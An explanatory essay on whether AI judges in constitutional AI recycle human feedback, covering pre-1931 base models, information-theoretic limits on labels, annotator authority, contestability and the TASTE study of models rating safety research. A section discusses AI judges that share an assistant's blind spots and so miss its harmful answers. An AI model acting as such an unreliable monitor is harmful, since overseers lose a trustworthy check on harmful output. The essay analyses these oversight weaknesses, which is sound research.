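The cleanest way to exclude assistant text is to train on writing from before assistants existed. Telling a modern model to ignore the assistant text it learned from is unlikely to work. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models prompted to write like people of an earlier period weren't convincing, and that even fine-tuned models can show traces of modern pretraining. The paper concluded that only pretraining from scratch on old text guarantees a result free of anachronism.

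Several such models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes the corpus as 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents, case law and similar material. The developers used conventional software to read the scanned pages because modern AI systems can insert present-day facts. For comparison, they also released a base model trained on modern text with the same architecture and amount of computation.

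A researcher could give both base models the same principle, worked examples and pairs of answers. The cases would have to make sense in 1930, so the wifi question might become one about steaming open a neighbour's letters. If the older model reliably chose the answer that advised against opening them, it could not have learned to do so from RLHF, either directly or through another model's transcripts.

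A failure would be harder to interpret. On a difficult four-choice science test, where guessing gives 25%, Talkie scores 35.6% and the modern Qwen3-4B scores 51.6%. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on text from 1700 to 1913, scores 27.9%. A model this weak might choose badly because it can't follow the question, or because it applies the norms of its time, which would often differ from a modern rater's on race or the position of women. Including some pairs with no moral content would help separate weak reasoning from different values.

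The test would have to use the base versions, because even a chat model limited to the English of 1913 can contain a little human feedback passed on by modern models. Talkie's developers trained its chat version with a modern language model as judge. Luo and colleagues tried harder to keep modern influence out and allowed almost no words in an answer that weren't in the old source text. But Claude Opus wrote instructions for 1,000 of these answers, and a modern model helped to choose which examples to keep.

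It is also hard to keep later text out of an old corpus. Talkie can name the US president in 1936, so its training data must include some later text. This is a serious problem for forecasting research but matters less here, because a few modern prefaces or library notes are very unlikely to include an assistant's replies.

A comparison closer to the present would avoid most of these difficulties. A developer could train two otherwise identical base models, one on web pages collected up to October 2022 and the other on the same amount of text from a few years later, and use both as plain judges. Everyday norms changed far less in those years than in the past century, and the wifi question would work with both models. The later text would differ in more than its assistant transcripts, so a third model, trained on the later pages with the transcripts filtered out, would help show whether they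 caused any gap between the first two.

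## How much AI feedback is recycled human feedback, and why it matters

Until somebody runs that comparison, a developer who wants to know how much of a judge's feedback is recycled has to rely on evidence that is easier to get. The developer can count the human labels, retrain the judge without them, compare the judge's verdicts with people's, or work out how much information the labels could have carried. These methods measure different things, so their results can differ widely without any of them being wrong.

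### Four measures of human input

An AI judge's verdicts can depend more on human labels even when it was trained on fewer of them. Suppose one judge is trained on 10,000 human comparisons, whose labels carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. It agrees with the raters on 90% of new pairs, but retraining it without the comparisons changes 3% of its verdicts. A second judge is trained on 200 comparisons, all of which mark down evasive answers, and retraining it without them changes 20% of its verdicts.

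| Method | What it can settle | Result for the 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Counting labels | What people judged, and how often | No harm labels for the new assistant, 135,296 helpfulness comparisons |
| Removing labels and retraining | Whether the verdicts depend on them | No clean test |
| Comparing verdicts with people's | Whether the judge could stand in for raters | Slightly worse than label-trained preference models on 438 questions |
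| Measuring information | The most that the labels could have conveyed | About 17 kilobytes |

A verdict is recycled to the extent that it depends on earlier human labels, so the only direct test is to remove those labels and see whether the verdict changes. Bai and colleagues came fairly close to this by comparing pretrained and helpful-only models on the same test questions. But they reported how often each model was right, and two models can be right equally often while failing on different questions. Counting the verdicts that differed between the two models would have been more useful here.

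The result of removing helpfulness labels also applies only to the cases tested. Removing them might change almost no verdicts about burglary but a third of the verdicts about medical advice, where cautious and useful answers often differ.

### Why agreement cannot show copying

Suppose a judge and a group of crowdworkers pick the same answer in 95 of 100 cases like the wifi one. The judge may have learned from the crowdworkers' labels, or it may have learned from books and forums what the crowdworkers learned from family and friends. Or one answer may be so clearly better that any competent reader would pick it. Each explanation could produce 95 matches, so we can't tell from the number which is correct. Economists call this a problem of identification, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* defines as whether we can use data to distinguish the true model from others that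 would produce the same observations.

If an AI judge shares the human raters' mistakes, that is better evidence that it learned from their labels than if it shares their correct answers. Mapmakers have sometimes drawn a street that doesn't exist, so that a rival who copies the map will copy the street too. Anthropic's helpfulness labels contain a similar error, because raters often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A judge that also favors dead links is therefore stronger evidence of copying than one that agrees with the raters about burglary. But a base model might favor links simply because good web pages have them, so the developer would still need to retrain without the labels to be sure.

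Human feedback can shape a model's judgments even when the model disagrees with people. Anthropic's preference models trained only on people's helpfulness labels learned from those labels to disagree with red teamers about harm more than half the time.

### Seventeen kilobytes

Information theory at least sets a limit on how much the labels could have conveyed. If the probability of one answer winning is *p*, a comparison carries on average

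H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A comparison carries the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely to win. If one answer is 90% likely to win, the comparison carries only about 0.47 bits. The 135,296 human comparisons therefore carried at most 135,296 bits, or about 17 kilobytes, which is roughly six pages of plain text.

The crowdworkers' comparisons probably carried less information about what Anthropic wanted. In earlier tests, crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of pairs. If the disagreements were random and equally likely in both directions, each crowdworker's pick gave about 0.05 bits of information (1 − H(0.63)) about which answer the researchers would have preferred. That adds up to about 0.8 kilobytes over all the comparisons.

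The 16 principles the judge used total about 345 words, or 2,320 characters, which take up 2.3 kilobytes at eight bits per character. But English is predictable, and by a common rough estimate it carries only about one bit of information per character, which would reduce the principles to 0.3 kilobytes. The critique and revision instructions from the supervised stage add another 5,070 characters, and the worked examples would add more.

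So the principles contain between 1/58 and 1/7 of the maximum information the labels could contain. But if we count only information about the researchers' preferences, the principles could contain almost three times as much as the labels. Neither estimate includes the requests that crowdworkers wrote. At an assumed 100 characters each, the 135,296 helpfulness requests would take up 13.5 megabytes, 800 times as much as the picks.

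The judge's 182,831 verdicts look more substantial. Stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, they would fill about 730 kilobytes. But by the data-processing inequality, they add no information about human values to what was already in the judge, the principles and the responses. If *V* stands for human values and *L* for the AI labels,

I(V; L | judge, principles, responses) = 0.

Here *I* is how much someone who already has everything listed after the bar could learn about human values from the labels. If Anthropic had lost the file of verdicts, it could have produced an equivalent one by running the judge again, but it could not have recovered the human comparisons that way.

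A judge can add new information if it has access to something outside itself, such as the result of running a program. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests judgment against this kind of evidence. A model chooses between two directions that an agent could take partway through a long task, and the recorded outcome determines which choice was better. Advice from a model trained to judge better raised an agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. Such outcomes are separate from both human labels and AI verdicts, but they can show only whether a task succeeded, not whether it should have been done.

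These sizes don't measure influence. Changing "less harmful" to "more harmful" in a principle alters four letters and could reverse every verdict of a judge that follows instructions. Seventeen kilobytes of choices about whether replies were too long might leave the verdict in the wifi example unchanged. Bai and colleagues made a similar point in a footnote, writing that because the principles involve so few bits, "it's worth studying these bits carefully".

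### Copied labels, learned norms or written rules

A developer who uses GPT-4o as a judge has good reason to think of AI feedback as indirect human feedback. OpenAI trained its assistants on human preferences, and the preference leakage experiments found that a judge's evaluative tendencies can persist through two generations of training on model-written text. The best counterexample is the 2022 constitutional AI judge, which had not been trained on preference labels. Crowdworkers still found the assistant trained with its feedback more harmless than the ones trained with RLHF.

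AI feedback can be called recycled human feedback if everything people have written counts as feedback. By that definition, a crowdworker's choice is recycled too, since crowdworkers also learned from other people what is rude or cruel. The description then fits every possible judge, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

The label-free experiments support a different account, in which AI feedback is an inexpensive way to elicit norms the model has already learned. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) takes roughly this view of constitutional AI. Coyne argues that when a model decides whether a principle applies, it provides evidence from its pretraining data about what the words mean. The strongest support for this account is that base models agreed with crowdworkers on at least 81% of everyday moral judgments without having learned from any of them.

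A corpus contains many norms, and which of them the judge applies depends on the question and on the base model, so the word "eliciting" makes the process sound more neutral than it is.

Bai and colleagues gave most of the credit to the principles. They chose the word "constitutional" because they could train less harmful systems "entirely through the specification of a short list of principles". Their best evidence is that rewriting a few principles made the assistant less accusatory, in their opinion, without any new labels.

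But the model's objection that wifi hacking invades privacy didn't come from any of the principles. The principles seem to have mainly affected the tone and which faults the model looked for, while the basic idea of harm came from the model. That is still a lot of influence, because people often agree that an answer is harmful but disagree about how firmly an assistant should say so.

These accounts predict different results from the removal test. If the verdicts are copied labels, they should change when a developer rebuilds the judge without those labels. If the principles determine the verdicts, deleting or rewriting the principles should change them. If the judge is applying norms learned in pretraining, neither change should affect the verdicts much, but pretraining on a different corpus should. For wifi hacking, the evidence favours learned norms. For evasive answers, it favours the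 written rule, or labels collected under the same instruction. Much of the dispute probably comes from people thinking of different verdicts.

### The standing of inherited judgment

Where a verdict came from doesn't determine how much weight it deserves. Coyne's paper is mainly about how much weight to give the verdicts of annotators, the people who label answers. Coyne distinguishes three roles they can have.

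Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at, and in this role an annotator who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake. Coyne's example is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early RLHF assistant. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

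Annotators can also provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Coyne puts Anthropic's April 2022 work in this category because the researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Designers who disagree with such annotators have a reason to reconsider their own views.

Finally, annotators can have authority, which gives designers a reason to follow their decision even if the designers think it is wrong, much as a government may be bound by a legislature. According to Coyne, annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have consented to be bound.

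Coyne describes constitutional AI as a mixture in which the principles extend the designers' judgment, and the model's application of them provides evidence or perhaps exercises authority, depending on what the model draws on. Coyne adds that such a mixture would often be incoherent in ordinary RLHF.

Inherited judgment doesn't seem to meet either of Coyne's conditions for authority. Nobody selected the writers in a pretraining corpus to represent anyone. People who post every day count for more than people who never post, and speakers of some languages hardly count at all. Developers haven't agreed to follow the corpus either, since they overrule it whenever they filter out a page or add a principle. The writers also didn't consent to the role, unlike crowdworkers, who know that their job is to judge an AI's answers.

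The lack of consent is less of a problem if developers treat the corpus only as evidence. Historians use private diaries to learn what people once thought was decent, without treating those views as binding. But even as evidence, a judge's verdict is easy to misread. For questions about community standards, such as whether a word is offensive, Coyne recommends keeping the percentage of people on each side, because designers want to know how opinion is divided.

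Bai and colleagues checked the judge's probabilities against answers their own team had chosen. If the judge is well calibrated, answers it gives a 60% probability will match the team's choice about six times in ten. The 60% doesn't measure how many people prefer those answers.

Developers can make the written principles more legitimate by involving more people in choosing them. Bai and colleagues thought a larger group of stakeholders should rewrite theirs, and in a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles. But the judge still has to interpret them. If the group votes for "respect" and the judge applies the word in the sense most common on English-language web pages, the members may have authorised something they didn't intend. They would need to check a sample of verdicts to find out.

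Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents decisions as somebody else's while keeping control of them. A company could do this with its training text by saying that its model learned right and wrong from humanity, even though the company chose the text, the principles and the cases.

### Who can object

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, are more worried about people's ability to challenge a model's values. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, chosen from work that cites four well-known papers. Of the 94, 79% neither defined nor described values, 91% didn't specify which group's values they meant, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values.

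Some of the papers treated people as too unreliable, slow or expensive to consult. Smart and colleagues call this trend "alignment without humans". They argue that replacing annotators with automated raters could close off other ways to contest values and put them into practice. Methods that researchers adopted for convenience would become standard, and the narrow idea of values built into them would be harder to question.

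OpenAI's labellers could raise difficult cases with the researchers in a shared chat room, according to the passage Coyne quotes. A rater who thinks an instruction is unfair to some group can say so there or quit. An AI judge applies the instruction 182,831 times, and nobody hears an objection unless someone reads the verdicts.

Still, the review covers only what researchers wrote, so it can't show whether anyone lost a chance to object. Some of its figures are also uncertain, since the reviewers agreed with one another only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Annotators may also have had little power to lose. OpenAI could turn away labellers who disagreed with its researchers, which made it hard for labellers to contest the researchers' values.

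The strongest reply to Smart and colleagues is that anyone can read a published constitution, quote a principle they think is mistaken and propose another. Tens of thousands of human labels often stay private, and Bai and colleagues point out that even when a company publishes them, nobody can feasibly summarise their combined effect. They also argue that developers have to choose some principles and can only decide whether to write them down.

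This reply is convincing for the principles but not for the inherited part of the verdicts. Someone who reads "choose the less harmful response" can't tell how the judge will treat a frank answer about drugs or a joke about religion. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that automating supervision could obscure decisions, and hoped that written reasoning would make them easier to follow. Outsiders could contest a judge much more effectively if the developer published a sample of its verdicts or let them submit their own cases.

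Smart and colleagues say that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives based on the company's claim that constitutional AI is aligned with human values, even though nobody had independently evaluated the approach.

### When the judge and the assistant share a mistake

A company that builds its judge and its assistant from the same pretrained model may give both the same blind spots. Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer to 10% of requests, and the judge misses 20% of harmful answers on a general test. If the judge misses the assistant's harmful answers at the same rate, 2% of requests get a harmful answer that it doesn't catch. If it misses 80% of them because the two models share blind spots, the figure is 8%, even though the judge's accuracy on the general test is the same.

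A second judge would help in the first case, reducing the 2% to 0.4% if its errors were independent of the first judge's. In the second case, it might catch nothing new if it had the same blind spot. Using another company's model is a sensible precaution, but both companies probably trained on many of the same web pages, and one model may have learned from the other's published answers.

Bai and colleagues wrote that AI supervision could keep up with more capable systems only if the supervisor becomes proportionally more capable and "remains aligned with our intended goals and constraints". Agreement between judge and assistant can't show that this condition holds, because the two can also agree when both are wrong. A developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the judgment both models inherited, such as a measurable outcome or a set of human labels kept out of training.

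### Judging safety research

Human labels are a weaker check when people are unsure. Safety research is a good example, because it often concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge such research. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

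At first, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. Agreement was 68% among revised scores in which the rater reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which one confident rater's scores differed by at least two points, and estimated that other researchers would agree with that rater 77% of the time. A more conventional calculation gave 83%, but it covered only 50 of the pairs.

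The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Every other model was within the range expected from guessing. The margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so the test was too small to rank the models.

Some of the errors were systematic. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal, despite instructions not to focus on it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, far worse than guessing. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Models from different companies were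 apparently judging which proposal responded better to the prompt, when the task was to judge which was better research.

Examples of the researchers' preferences didn't reliably help. Some models improved, but their explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

Two of the models that scored near chance, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents, so general progress in AI had evidently not solved the problem. The lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, that could be bad luck, but it could also come from a consistent preference for something the researchers didn't value.

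*TASTE* is consistent with the idea that models fail to inherit human judgment where human text offers little guidance, but it doesn't prove that idea. The researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, so they had no settled norm for a model to absorb. But they did agree on many of the filtered pairs, so there was something to learn, and the models mostly failed to learn it. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had roughly ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote fairly little before they answered.

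*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar gap with a different method and more than 90,000 proposals. Six models read research published up to 2025 and proposed new projects in four fields. The researchers then compared the proposals with papers published in those fields in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that people pursued. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models were probably not finding good ideas that people had missed.

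Models can do better when they are judged against something other than opinion. Anthropic built automated researchers that look for fixes for one alignment failure at a time, training a model for about 30 minutes per attempt and keeping what improves its score. It considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. No such benchmark exists for whether a safety proposal is worth pursuing, so Baig and colleagues had to use the human researchers' opinions as the standard.
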